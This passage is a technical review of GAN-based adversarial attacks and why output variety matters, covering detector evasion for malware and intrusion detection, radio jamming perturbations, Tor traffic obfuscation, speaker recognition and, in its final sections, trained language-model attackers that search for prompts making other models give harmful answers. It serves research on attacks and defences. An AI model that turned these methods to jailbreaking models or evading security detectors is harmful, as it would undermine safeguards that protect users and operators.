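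Seven types of detector caught 73% to 85% of the original denial-of-service records and at most 1.56% of the altered ones. When Lin and colleagues kept the generator from changing 12 more features, detection rose to 70.97% for nearest neighbours and 48.44% for a neural network, but stayed at 0.62% for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. Evasion depended heavily on how many features the generator could change. The results for attacks that gain unauthorised access are less informative, because the detectors caught only 0.64% to 12.66% of those records before any change.

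Lin and colleagues chose a Wasserstein loss for stable training. In an ordinary GAN, this loss can also help prevent missing modes, because the critic compares generated samples with real ones. IDSGAN's critic instead compares records that the detector classifies as normal with records that it classifies as attacks. A generated record that evades the detector therefore counts as normal, and the loss doesn't penalise the generator for repeating it. A generator that wrote the same normal-looking values into every record could reach the same detection rates, and Lin and colleagues report no figure that would distinguish it from a varied generator.

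Zolbayar and colleagues criticise IDSGAN for changing features by any amount, which can produce invalid traffic, and for relying on a fixed list of functional features. Their own generator enforces rules between features and penalises large changes. In a test with very little training data for the attacker, it evaded detection 75% of the time, compared with 19% for IDSGAN and 0.5% for AdvGAN. The constraints do not explain the whole gap, since Lin and colleagues had given IDSGAN half of the NSL-KDD training set.

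In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against a discriminator that voted together with three frozen classifiers. Their generator receives only the features it may change, with noise added, so it cannot fit its changes to the fixed part of a record. On NSL-KDD, the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 76.67 to 59.01 for logistic regression but only from 77.05 to 76.30 for nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours also withstood IDSGAN best once more features were fixed. On a second data set, UNSW-NB15, a decision tree scored higher on the altered records than on the originals. Here too, the only evidence about the generator is F1 scores and detection rates, which do not measure how many different records it produces.

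### Vectors that match no real program

The main objection to all of these experiments is that the altered vector may not correspond to anything an attacker could build. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains the vectors, from the problem space, which contains the actual programs. A function $\varphi$ turns a program $z$ into its vector $x$, and for software there is usually no way to run $\varphi$ backwards. To realise a planned change $\delta$, the attacker has to alter the program and accept what comes with it:

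$$\varphi(\mathbf T(z))=x+\delta+\eta$$

Here $\mathbf T$ is the series of alterations and $\eta$ is the side-effect features. For instance, adding one function call may also require valid parameters and other supporting code, which change further features.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four requirements for a real attack. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the program must still do its job, it must look plausible to a person inspecting it, and the change must survive automatic clean-up such as the removal of unused code. MalGAN's rule against removing features partly addresses the second requirement but does not address the last two.

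Side effects also undermine any measure of variety taken on the vectors. Two different vectors may both be impossible, or may lead to the same program once the attacker has made it work. Conversely, Pierazzi and colleagues note that adding the same code to two programs can have different side effects. A diversity regulariser that compares vectors could thus reward a generator for producing varied vectors that no program can have.

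One reply is that attacks in the problem space do exist. Pierazzi and colleagues built one for Android that inserts code from benign apps into malicious ones, and tested it on a data set of 170,000 apps. The attack evaded both a well-known detector and a hardened version of it, and took minutes per app. Detectors therefore do have this weakness, even if MalGAN's particular vectors don't correspond to real programs.

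Another reply is that defenders may not need realistic samples. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack on a program exists only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (Doan, 2023) uses this result. Because every valid altered program maps to one of the possible feature-space attacks, a detector that resists all of them also resists the real ones. Doan reports robustness gains of up to 15% on more than 20 million samples.

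The argument holds only if the detector resists all feature-space attacks, or at least those that real programs can carry out. A collapsed generator produces only a few attacks, and real programs may not be able to carry out any of them. Variety therefore matters more for training a detector this way than for evading one.

### Training detectors on generated samples

In a recent defence by Soltani and colleagues, seven classifiers feed a final one. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal traffic, then checks whatever they accept as benign and flags records it reproduces badly. Adding samples from the generator and from the fast gradient sign method to the training data raised the detection rate from 77.80% to 92.99% on NSL-KDD and from 86.23% to 99.97% on UNSW-NB15.

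Those rates refer to unmodified traffic. On records altered by the generator, the defence detected 87.55% and 91.24%. Soltani and colleagues also report an accuracy of 77.71% on unmodified UNSW-NB15 records. If this accuracy and the 99.97% detection rate describe the same detector, it misses almost no attacks, so nearly all of its errors are false alarms, which make up about 22% of all records. Such a detector would catch most new attacks whether or not the generated samples were varied.

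A detector learns less from samples that are alike. *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021) describes this for chatbots, where a generator found one pattern that worked in most contexts, and training on its similar outputs left the discriminator less robust. *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (2026) describes the same problem in generators that supply extra training records for intrusion detectors, since collapse leaves rare attack patterns uncovered. The method adds a term that keeps generated records close to what a frozen autoencoder can reproduce, and a small network that rebalances the losses during training. According to *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector against Powerful Adversary* (2025), adversarial training also helps less when traffic features do not fully match real attacks. Liu, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion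 Detection Systems*, warn that records can resemble real data statistically and still break network protocol rules.

Retraining detectors may also help little. Hoang and colleagues cite AAGAN, a generator of Android malware that fooled detectors in 99% of cases and still succeeded in 89% after five rounds of retraining. This is better evidence that the detectors still had weaknesses than that the generator's output was varied, since the generator may have been retrained too.

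Few experiments in the wider literature could separate these effects. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 289 publications on GAN-based defences, covering work up to June 2026. Of the 231 with original experiments, 13.4% tested the effect of removing a component and 6.9% repeated their runs. None of the 289 showed sustained use in a working system.

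## Why does variety matter in attacks on radio, network traffic and speech systems?

An attacker who wants to disrupt a radio link cannot study the next signal in advance, as a malware author can study a program, because the signal doesn't exist until the transmitter sends it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018), Sadeghi and Larsson therefore looked for a universal perturbation, built from what the perturbations for many sample signals have in common, instead of computing a new one for each input. Attackers who alter packets in a live internet connection or play a sound while someone is talking face the same constraint.

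A generator for such attacks receives only a latent vector. AdvGAN's perturbations can vary with its input images, but a generator without image inputs produces exactly the same perturbation every time if it ignores its latent vector.

A radio receiver can easily remove a perturbation that stays the same. Transmitters regularly send pilot signals, which the receiver knows in advance and uses to measure the channel's distortion. If the receiver subtracts the known pilot from what arrived, only noise and the attacker's perturbation remain. Averaging over many pilots removes most of the noise, and the receiver can then subtract the perturbation from every later signal. The attacker therefore needs varied perturbations even if nobody retrains the target.

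Researchers still study single vectors. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) uses one against systems that recognise a transmitter by its hardware, and presents computing the vector once for all signals as an advantage. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) computes universal perturbations against neural networks that correct transmission errors. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) proposes a defence, a classifier that can refuse suspicious signals.

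### A generator that imitates noise

Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, replaced the single vector with a generator. They attacked an autoencoder link, in which one neural network encodes four bits as a signal and another decodes it; a classifier that recognises 11 types of modulation (ways of putting information on a radio wave); and a receiver for OFDM, a scheme that spreads data over many frequencies.

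The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into a perturbation, and training maximises

$$\mathbb E_z\Big[\sum_y \ell\big(f(\mathcal M(y,G(z))),\,f(y)\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal R(G(z))\Big]$$

Here $y$ is a received signal, including its noise, $f$ is the frozen target network and $\ell$ is its loss. The function $\mathcal M$ scales the perturbation down if its power exceeds a limit $p$, then adds it to the signal. The attacker's transmitter is not synchronised with the legitimate one, so the perturbation arrives with an unpredictable phase. Training therefore rotates each perturbation by a random angle, so the generator must learn patterns that work at any angle.

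The term $\mathcal R$ comes from a discriminator that tries to tell perturbations from Gaussian noise, the kind that a receiver expects from the channel. Bahramali and colleagues tested three weights on the autoencoder link, with perturbations at a quarter of the signal's power:

| Weight $\alpha$ | Discriminator's F1 score | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 1 | strongest |
| 50 | 0.61 | slightly weaker |
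| 500 | 0.53 | much weaker, but still damaging |

An F1 score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

This discriminator can discourage collapse in a way that AdvGAN's cannot, because it receives the perturbation alone and not added to a varied photograph. It compares the perturbation with fresh samples of noise, so a generator that repeated one vector would be easy to detect. Most attack generators have no such distribution to copy. A perfect copy would be a weak attack, though, because pure Gaussian noise is ordinary jamming and does much less harm at the same power. That probably explains why the attack weakened so much at the highest weight.

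The F1 scores also come from a small discriminator, with a single hidden layer of 50 units, trained alongside the generator. A larger discriminator trained afterwards on captured perturbations might detect more of them, but Bahramali and colleagues do not report such a test.

### What is left after subtraction

Bahramali and colleagues add the $\ell_2$ distance between consecutive outputs to the objective that the generator maximises, to make the perturbations differ from one another. Unlike the ratio terms used for images, this term doesn't divide by the distance between latent vectors. It also needs no separate upper bound, because the power limit already restricts how far apart the outputs can be.

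A short calculation shows why distance is the right thing to reward against a receiver that averages. Let $\delta_i$ be the perturbation on pilot $i$, $n_i$ the noise and $\mu$ the mean of all the generator's perturbations. After subtracting the known pilots, the receiver averages what remains:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m(\delta_i+n_i)\;\approx\;\mu$$

With 10,000 pilots, the average contains only a ten-thousandth of one pilot's noise power. When the receiver subtracts $\hat\mu$ from a later signal that carries a perturbation $\delta$, it leaves $\delta-\mu$ behind. The average power of this remainder is

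$$\mathbb E\|\delta-\mu\|^2=\mathbb E\|\delta\|^2-\|\mu\|^2$$

The mean disappears and the variance survives. For a single vector, $\delta$ always equals $\mu$ and nothing is left. For two independent outputs $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ of the same generator,

$$\mathbb E\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|^2=2\,\mathbb E\|\delta-\mu\|^2$$

so pushing outputs apart raises the power that subtraction cannot remove. If a generator has $K$ equally common outputs, all perpendicular and all at the power limit $p$, the mean has power $p/K$. Half of the attack's power survives with two outputs and 90% with ten.

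A generator can also beat the averaging defence with only two outputs, $v$ and $-v$. Their mean is zero, so the receiver subtracts nothing and the attack keeps all its power. The generator can easily find such a pair because rotating a wave by 180 degrees turns $v$ into $-v$, and it has learned to work at every angle. The average squared distance between two outputs is then $2p$, as high as the power limit allows. The plain distance that Bahramali and colleagues use is better at distinguishing this pair from a varied set, because it averages $\sqrt p$ for the pair and approaches $1.41\sqrt p$ for many perpendicular outputs. Their term therefore does reward real spread. But surviving averaging shows only that an attack's mean is small. A receiver that grouped the pilot residues into clusters would find the pair at once, and could then try subtracting each one.

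The random phase also complicates the defence, because if the phase changed with every pilot, even a single vector would average to zero and the defence would miss it. The defence therefore works only if the phase stays constant while the pilots arrive or the receiver corrects for the changes.

### How much the defender knows

Bahramali and colleagues tried subtraction with three kinds of defender on the autoencoder link:

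| What the defender knows | What the defender subtracts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the generator | Average over 10,000 pilots | Cancelled the attack without the distance term, failed with it |
| The generator's design and training data | Output of a generator that the defender trained | More errors than before |
| The generator's design and learned weights | Output of the attacker's own generator | Cancelled the attack |

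The averaging result is the clearest evidence in this field that an attack generator collapses without a diversity regulariser and that the regulariser matters. Without the distance term, the outputs were so alike that one average removed them, even though the generator received fresh random numbers each time. Adding the distance term was the only change, and it made the defence fail. Bahramali and colleagues write that the other two systems behaved similarly but do not show those results. They also do not report distances between outputs, so it is unclear whether the improved generator had thousands of distinct perturbations or a handful that happened to cancel out.

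A defender who built their own generator did harm because subtracting a wrong guess at the perturbation doubles the interference power. If two perturbations are unrelated, have mean zero and each have power $p$, their difference has power $2p$.

A defender who holds the weights also needs the attacker's latent vector to cancel the attack exactly, and Bahramali and colleagues do not explain how the defender would get it. If their defender drew new random numbers and still cancelled the attack, the outputs must barely have depended on those numbers, which would be many-to-one collapse. They consider a defender with access to the weights unrealistic, because pilots do not reveal them.

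On modulation recognition, the generator reduced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.23 even though the defender tried to subtract the attack, whereas a single vector reduced it only to 0.67. The defender subtracted an average over 10,000 pilots against the single vector, but the output of another generator against the generator. Subtracting a wrong guess adds interference, so a receiver that did nothing would probably have done better than 0.23. The gap therefore overstates how much variety protects the attacker from a sensible defender, although subtraction did defeat the single vector.

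Without any defence, the generator had no advantage over the single vector on modulation recognition and only a slight one on OFDM. This is expected against a fixed classifier, where the best single attack is enough. The generator did better on the autoencoder link, which Bahramali and colleagues attribute to easier optimisation.

The generator also remained more effective than the single vector after the defender retrained the target on perturbations. It could still raise the autoencoder's block error rate, the share of messages decoded wrongly, by four orders of magnitude with perturbations at a quarter of the signal's power, while the single vector had little effect. On OFDM, the generator raised the bit error rate ninefold, and the single vector's effect was negligible.

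### Other generators for wireless systems

A real radio channel weakens and distorts a perturbation before it reaches the receiver. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, Sinha and Soysal (2023) trained a generator with two discriminators for an attacker who knows only the statistics of this distortion. One discriminator compares the perturbation, as it would arrive, with Gaussian noise. The other compares it with gradient-based perturbations that would be effective if there were no distortion. The second discriminator also gives the generator working attacks to imitate, which attackers usually lack. These attacks change with every batch of training signals, so the generator needs some variety to copy them well.

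Against a modulation classifier, the attack needed about half the power of earlier methods (3 dB less) to cause the same drop in accuracy. Sinha and Soysal also adapted Bahramali and colleagues' generator to the distorting channel, and it performed about as well as a single vector adapted in the same way. This is a second case where variety brought no gain against an undefended classifier.

Sinha and Soysal then used the design for defence by training a generator with a different architecture from the attacker's and adding its outputs to the classifier's training data. This made the classifier markedly more accurate under attack. Bahramali and colleagues had found that training on the outputs of a defender's own generator helped much less. One possible reason for the difference is that Sinha and Soysal used no distance term, so two independently trained generators may have ended up with similar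 perturbations. The studies also used different channels and power levels, and Sinha and Soysal did not measure how varied either generator's outputs were.

*GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack* (2025) attributes its attack's advantage over three earlier attacks to training with a Wasserstein loss, which it credits with reducing mode collapse. The generator turns five random numbers into a perturbation of seven numbers. When the perturbation and noise had equal power, the attack raised the block error rate by 119.7%, compared with 49.4% to 72.7% for the earlier attacks.

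That explanation is doubtful. Variety does not raise the average success of an attack on a frozen receiver, so reducing mode collapse would not by itself cause more errors. The paper does not measure variety or compare the Wasserstein loss with an ordinary one in the same generator. The competing attacks were not GANs, so the difference could come from almost any part of the design.

Work in 2026 has moved on to more complicated settings without settling this. In *Intelligent Disruption*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated four attackers who each target a different receiver at the same time. Their combined interference could reveal them, so one network limits their power while a GAN produces the perturbations from noise and information about the channel. The attack had the highest success rate of the six methods compared and changed the received signal least. Its success rate also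 had the lowest standard deviation, which measures how steady the attack is as channels change, not how much the perturbations differ.

### Copies of one good perturbation

WiFi sensing systems infer what people are doing from how their bodies disturb WiFi signals. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, attacked systems that recognise gestures, monitor breathing, identify users and locate people indoors. They first searched for a universal perturbation without a generator and found 100 candidates, one of which worked best. Because a defender could detect and remove a fixed pattern, they then trained a GAN on the candidates to produce substitutes, using the pull-away term to make them differ from one another. The attacker switched to a new substitute every 0.2 seconds.

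This GAN is trained without the target and only has to imitate perturbations that already work. The substitutes were nearly as harmful as the best perturbation, differing on average by 0.8 to 2.1 points across the four tasks. Accuracy at recognising fifteen gestures fell to 9.2%, close to the 6.7% that guessing would give. The other candidates from the search did clearly worse, so switching between those would have weakened the attack much more.

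Cao and colleagues report that the substitutes were, on average, more than ten times as far apart as repeated transmissions of the best perturbation. They measured this after reducing the data to two dimensions with t-SNE, which plots complex data without preserving distances, so the factor of ten means little.

Cao and colleagues' countermeasure is a better test. They retrained the sensing models to recognise perturbations as an extra class, using samples from the attack, and average detection exceeded 97% in both rooms they tested. The extra training took about forty minutes. Random switching defeats a defender who subtracts one fixed pattern, but it did not stop a classifier from learning what the patterns have in common. They do not give a false-alarm rate. They also did not repeat the test with only the original perturbation, which would have shown whether variety made detection harder.

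### Hiding patterns in live network traffic

Encryption hides the content of internet traffic but not the timing, size and direction of its packets. Traffic analysis uses these patterns to guess which website someone is visiting, or to link the two ends of a connection through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Attacking the classifier may protect people here, since a Tor relay could alter the patterns to defeat a spying internet provider.

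In *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*, Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2020) built generators for this purpose. They call the perturbations "blind" because the relay has to alter each packet as it passes, without knowing what comes next. The relay can delay packets, pad them or insert dummies, but dropping any would break the connection. The generators in the malware experiments edited finished network records, so they did not have to make changes as traffic passed.

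DeepCorr, a system that links Tor connections, found 88% of true pairs when it allowed one false match per thousand. Adding random Laplace delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds cut this to 78%. Learned delays of the same size cut it to 68%, or to 71% with a discriminator that pushes the delays towards a Laplace distribution, the shape of natural variation in packet timing.

Nasr and colleagues argue that variety matters because a defender who faces only a few perturbations can identify them and train against them. Their generator's loss has no distance term. To show that its outputs vary, they generated 5,000 perturbations against DeepCorr and plotted the distances between them. The perturbations had similar effects on DeepCorr's accuracy. Distances alone don't show that the perturbations vary in what makes them harmful, since random delays also lie far apart. The perturbations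 could share one harmful component and differ only in the rest.

Their own countermeasure tests the claim further. The defender knows the attack's objective, generates perturbations for every type of target, adds them to the training data and retrains. This table gives the accuracy of Deep Fingerprinting, a classifier that recognises websites. Its accuracy without an attack is 92%. The attacker inserts dummy packets among the 5,000 that the classifier reads.

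| Packets inserted | No defence | Adversarial training borrowed from images | Tailored defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| 100 | 28% | 48% | 60% |
| 500 | 8% | 19% | 24% |

The tailored defence works well against weak attacks but recovers little against strong ones. On DeepCorr, with a stricter limit on false matches, the strongest timing attack cut detection from 79% to 13%, and the tailored defence raised it only to 23%. The defence also lengthened training by orders of magnitude, which Nasr and colleagues say makes it impractical for large models.

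Some of this resilience may come from variety, but strong perturbations could also destroy information that the classifier needs, in which case retraining would not help. A run with one fixed perturbation of the same strength would separate the two explanations. If the classifier recovered from that one but not from the generator's, variety would be the reason.

### Speech

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains a generator against a frozen speaker recogniser, a model that identifies people by voice. The generator turns 100 random numbers into a 200-millisecond sound, which the attacker repeats for the length of the recording. The loss rewards misidentification up to a threshold and penalises loud perturbations.

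| Data set | Speakers | Error without attack | Error under attack | Attacks that reached a chosen speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 462 | 1.52% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| LibriSpeech | 2,484 | 0.30% | 96.3% | 64.1% |

The last column averages the results for five target speakers per data set, which on LibriSpeech ranged from 40.8% to 95.5%. The perturbations that produced the 97.0% result had a signal-to-noise ratio of 49.87 dB. The altered recordings scored 3.00 on a standard speech-quality scale, which Li and colleagues describe as noticeable but not intrusive. The 96.3% result on LibriSpeech required a louder perturbation, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 31.15 dB.

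Li and colleagues present their generator's ability to produce many different universal perturbations as an advantage. To support this, they mixed two random latent vectors in six proportions and tested each result. The error rate stayed between 94.5% and 98.3%, so the attack works all the way from one latent vector to the other. A generator that produced the same perturbation for every latent vector would also pass this test. The loudness varied by up to 1 dB, so the outputs were not identical, but Li and colleagues report no distances between them, and their loss does not reward differences between outputs.

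Repetition is harder for a defender to exploit in speech than in radio, because speech contains no known pilot signals. Without the clean recording, the defender has to average 200-millisecond segments of the audio to try to cancel out the speech. At 49.87 dB the speech has about 100,000 times the power of the perturbation, and averaging $m$ unrelated segments reduces the speech power by a factor of only $m$. The remaining speech would fall to the perturbation's power after about 100,000 segments, or more than five hours of audio carrying the same pattern. A defender who has the recogniser can train a similar generator and retrain the recogniser on its outputs much sooner.

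Cai, Doshi and Valle (2018), in *Attacking Speaker Recognition with Deep Generative Models*, generated speech from scratch. Their Wasserstein GAN produces spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time, and trains on real speech from the people the recogniser is meant to identify. The GAN's training does not use the recogniser, which was about 85% accurate at identifying 102 speakers and rejecting environmental sounds.

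The untargeted attack can use any speaker's identity. Cai and colleagues report that the generator learned all the speakers without mode collapse. They assigned each generated spectrogram to a speaker by finding its five nearest neighbours among real recordings, measured in the recogniser's internal features. Counting speakers this way cannot detect many-to-one collapse, and it relies on the attacked network to identify the speakers.

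The result still fits the theory. The usual remedies for mode dropping apply because this generator learns to imitate real data, and its critic compares its output directly with speech from every speaker.

For targeted attacks, which imitate a particular person's voice, Cai and colleagues added a term to the critic's loss that gives real speech from other people a low score. The critic then learns what distinguishes the target speaker as well as what speech in general looks like. For one speaker, the share of spectrograms that the recogniser assigned to someone else fell from 0.38 to 0.12. Variety across speakers would make this attack fail, but variety within the target's voice could still matter, because a system that stores earlier login attempts could refuse a near-copy. Cai and colleagues did not measure variety within a voice.

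## What happens when the adversarial inputs are text?

Text consists of discrete words, so a generator cannot change it by tiny amounts as it can an image or a radio signal. At each position, a text generator computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the program picks one. Suppose "good" has probability 0.6 and a small change to the generator's weights raises this to 0.601. The program will almost always pick the same word, so the discriminator receives the same sentence and returns the same score. The gradient of the score with respect to the generator's weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it gives the generator no direction in which to improve.

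MalGAN had the same problem with rounded features and trained on the unrounded numbers instead. This works less well for text, because a discriminator can easily learn to reject blends such as 60% "good" and 40% "fine", which are not words. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) adds that a discriminator can only score a finished sentence, whereas the generator needs feedback on each word.

### Searching a latent space

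Zhao and colleagues, in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017), did not train a generator to fool anything. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on ordinary data, along with an inverter $I$, a network that maps an input back to a latent vector. To attack a classifier $f$ on an input $x$, they looked for the latent vector nearest to $I(x)$ whose output gets a different label:

$$\min_z \|z-I(x)\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(z))\neq f(x)$$

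The search moves outwards from $I(x)$ in rings. The program draws random vectors at a distance between $r$ and $r+\Delta r$ from $I(x)$, generates an output from each, and runs the classifier on the outputs. If no label changes, it increases $r$ by $\Delta r$ and tries again. Otherwise it returns the mislabelled output whose vector is closest to $I(x)$. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that a second version of the search was about four times faster and fooled classifiers about as well. On handwritten digits, the changes appeared around the relevant features of the image rather than as scattered noise.

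The search needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works on discrete text and in the black-box setting. According to the 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples*, Zhao and colleagues applied it to image classification, machine translation and textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

This generator is not trained to fool the classifier, so the fooling loss cannot make it collapse. The variety of its sentences depends on how well the GAN covers the data. If the GAN never produces a certain kind of sentence, the search cannot find adversarial inputs of that kind. If many latent vectors lead to the same sentence, the search tests that sentence repeatedly and has to move further out in latent space to find a new one.

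### Learning from rewards

Yu and colleagues instead treated the generator as a reinforcement learner. It writes a sentence $y$, the discriminator returns a score $R(y)$, and training raises the probability of high-scoring sentences. This uses the identity

$$\nabla\,\mathbb E_{y\sim P}[R(y)]=\mathbb E_{y\sim P}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log P(y)\big]$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability that the generator gives to its own sentence. The gradient passes through $P$, which changes smoothly with the weights, so the discriminator only has to supply a number. To score an unfinished sentence, SeqGAN uses Monte Carlo search, which completes the sentence several times at random and averages the scores.

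Training a text generator with a reward can make collapse harder to reverse. An image generator can use the discriminator's gradient to find small changes that would raise the score, including changes it has never produced. A reward gives information only about sentences the generator has written, so once a kind of sentence becomes very rare, training almost never samples it and has little chance to make it common again.

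### One reply for most conversations

*An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* applies reinforcement learning to chatbots, with the aim of producing a discriminator that can tell human replies from machine-written ones and is hard to fool with nonsense. The discriminator learns to pick the human reply from pairs of one human and one machine reply to the same conversation. The generator, a language model already trained to write replies, writes several for each conversation. The reward for each reply is its discriminator score minus the group's average score.

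The two networks train in turns. In the attack phase, the generator trains against a fixed discriminator until the discriminator's accuracy falls below a threshold or the generator reaches a step limit. In the defence phase, the discriminator trains on the generator's replies until its accuracy rises above a higher threshold or it reaches its own step limit.

With only the human-or-machine discriminator, the generator collapsed. It found a pattern that fooled the discriminator in most conversations and used it largely regardless of what the other person had said. This is expected when a generator maximises its average reward against a fixed target and one pattern scores well everywhere.

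The remedy was a second classifier, trained to tell the real reply to a conversation from a reply picked at random from elsewhere. The reward uses the geometric mean of the two scores:

$$s(y|x)=\sqrt{s_{\text{machine}}(y|x)\;s_{\text{random}}(y|x)}$$

Suppose a stock reply scores 0.95 for seeming human and 0.05 for fitting the conversation. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.22, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5. A reply that scores 0.6 and 0.8 has a geometric mean of 0.69. The best reply now depends on the conversation, so the generator can't use one pattern everywhere. But the second classifier doesn't compare replies with one another, so the generator could still write the same reply every time it receives the same conversation.

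The method also varies the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. If one word is nine times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is about 1,500 times as likely at 0.3 and only 1.25 times as likely at 10. The program draws the temperature from 0.3, 1, 10 and 100, so the discriminator trains on text ranging from the generator's most likely replies to nearly random words.

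At the start of each attack phase, the program resets the generator to its original weights, because early generators often learned to write ungrammatical replies that were new to the discriminator, and further training rarely made such a generator fluent again. The discriminator also trains on replies from every earlier generator, and each defence phase continues until the discriminator handles all of them or the phase reaches its step limit. This replay guards against the forgetting seen in ordinary GANs.

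The table compares four discriminators. The supervised one trained only on a fixed set of replies. The GAN-style one had the diversity measures but no resets or replay. The discriminator trains on pairs, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

| Source of the machine replies | Supervised | GAN-style | No diversity measures | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst learned attacker | 0.518 | 0.410 | 0.350 | 0.853 |
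| Copy of an earlier turn | 0.977 | 0.816 | 0.550 | 0.967 |
| DialoGPT, most likely words | 0.807 | 0.544 | 0.632 | 0.877 |
| DialoGPT, random sampling | 0.458 | 0.482 | 0.597 | 0.695 |
| GPT-3, most likely words | 0.699 | 0.780 | 0.732 | 0.857 |
| GPT-3, random sampling | 0.460 | 0.589 | 0.546 | 0.626 |

Adversarial training without the diversity measures produced a discriminator that did worse than the supervised one it started from, both against the worst learned attacker and against a program that copies an earlier turn. The supervised discriminator caught 97.7% of the copies, but after training on attacks that resembled one another, it caught 55.0%. Training on a narrow set of attacks can therefore make a defender lose abilities it already had.

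The full method's advantage is much smaller on replies sampled from GPT-3, which were not used to train any discriminator. The experiments also remove the method's changes several at a time, so they cannot separate the effect of the second classifier from that of the varied temperature, or the effect of the resets from that of the replay.

### Language models that attack language models

Most recent work on text attacks starts from a large language model that can already write fluently, and trains it to find prompts that make another model give harmful answers. Developers call this red teaming, and use it to find such failures before release and train against them. The attacker is not a GAN generator. No discriminator compares its prompts with real ones, and the random choice of words replaces the latent vector. But it has the same fooling objective:

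$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the attacker, $y$ is a prompt, and $R(y)$ is the score that a judge, usually another trained classifier, gives to the target's answer. If the target is frozen, the objective is again an average of scores for individual outputs, so the attacker can maximise it by always producing the single highest-scoring prompt.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added rewards for novelty. Their objective is

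$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[R-\beta\,KL(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x|z)+\sum_i\lambda_iB_i(x)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is the instruction given to the attacker, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model. The KL term keeps the attacker close to the reference model. Too large a $\beta$ makes the attacker imitate that model, which may be bad at finding failures. The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which pays more for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write. The novelty rewards $B_i$ use two measures of text similarity and fall as the attacker repeats itself. An overused prompt thus loses value even though the target never changes, much as an overused image does in an ordinary GAN.

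Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, found that attackers trained with such rewards still collapsed or failed to write effective prompts. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, report results for a small attacker with 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled 1,024 prompts from each attacker and counted the groups of similar prompts among the successful ones.

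| Training method | Prompts that succeed | Groups among them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
| The same with a novelty reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The standard attacker wrote about 940 successful prompts that formed only three groups. The novelty reward cut its success rate by more than half and added about one group, a gain within the variation between runs. This comparison comes from the designers of a competing method, and a different weight on novelty might have done better. Rainbow Teaming has a fixed language model fill a grid of preset styles and topics with prompts, instead of training an attacker.

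### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, changes the objective itself. It trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, $\pi(y)=R(y)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. In the two-attack example, with success rates of 90% and 80%, the attacker would use the better attack 53% of the time and succeed 85.3% of the time. This target is the distribution that maximises

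$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\log R(y)]+\mathcal H(\pi)$$

so a GFlowNet amounts to an entropy reward with a fixed weight, applied to the logarithm of the usual reward.

Like a generator trained with an entropy reward, a GFlowNet can produce mostly failures when failures vastly outnumber successes, unless the judge scores failures very close to zero. Kwon and colleagues note that a toxicity classifier may give gibberish a score of 0.2 to 0.3. When they trained on the judge's raw score, neither the usual GFlowNet loss nor their own found any successful attacks.

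The usual loss is

$$\big(\log Z_\theta+\log\pi(y)-\log R(y)\big)^2$$

where $Z_\theta$ is a learned estimate of $Z$. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, and Kwon and colleagues attribute collapse in GFlowNets to errors in this estimate. If $Z_\theta$ is ten times too small, for example, the loss pushes every sampled prompt towards ten times its proper probability. The probabilities of all prompts must add up to 1, so those sampled early gain at the expense of the rest.

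Stable-GFlowNet compares two prompts at a time instead:

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}-\log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\Big)^2$$

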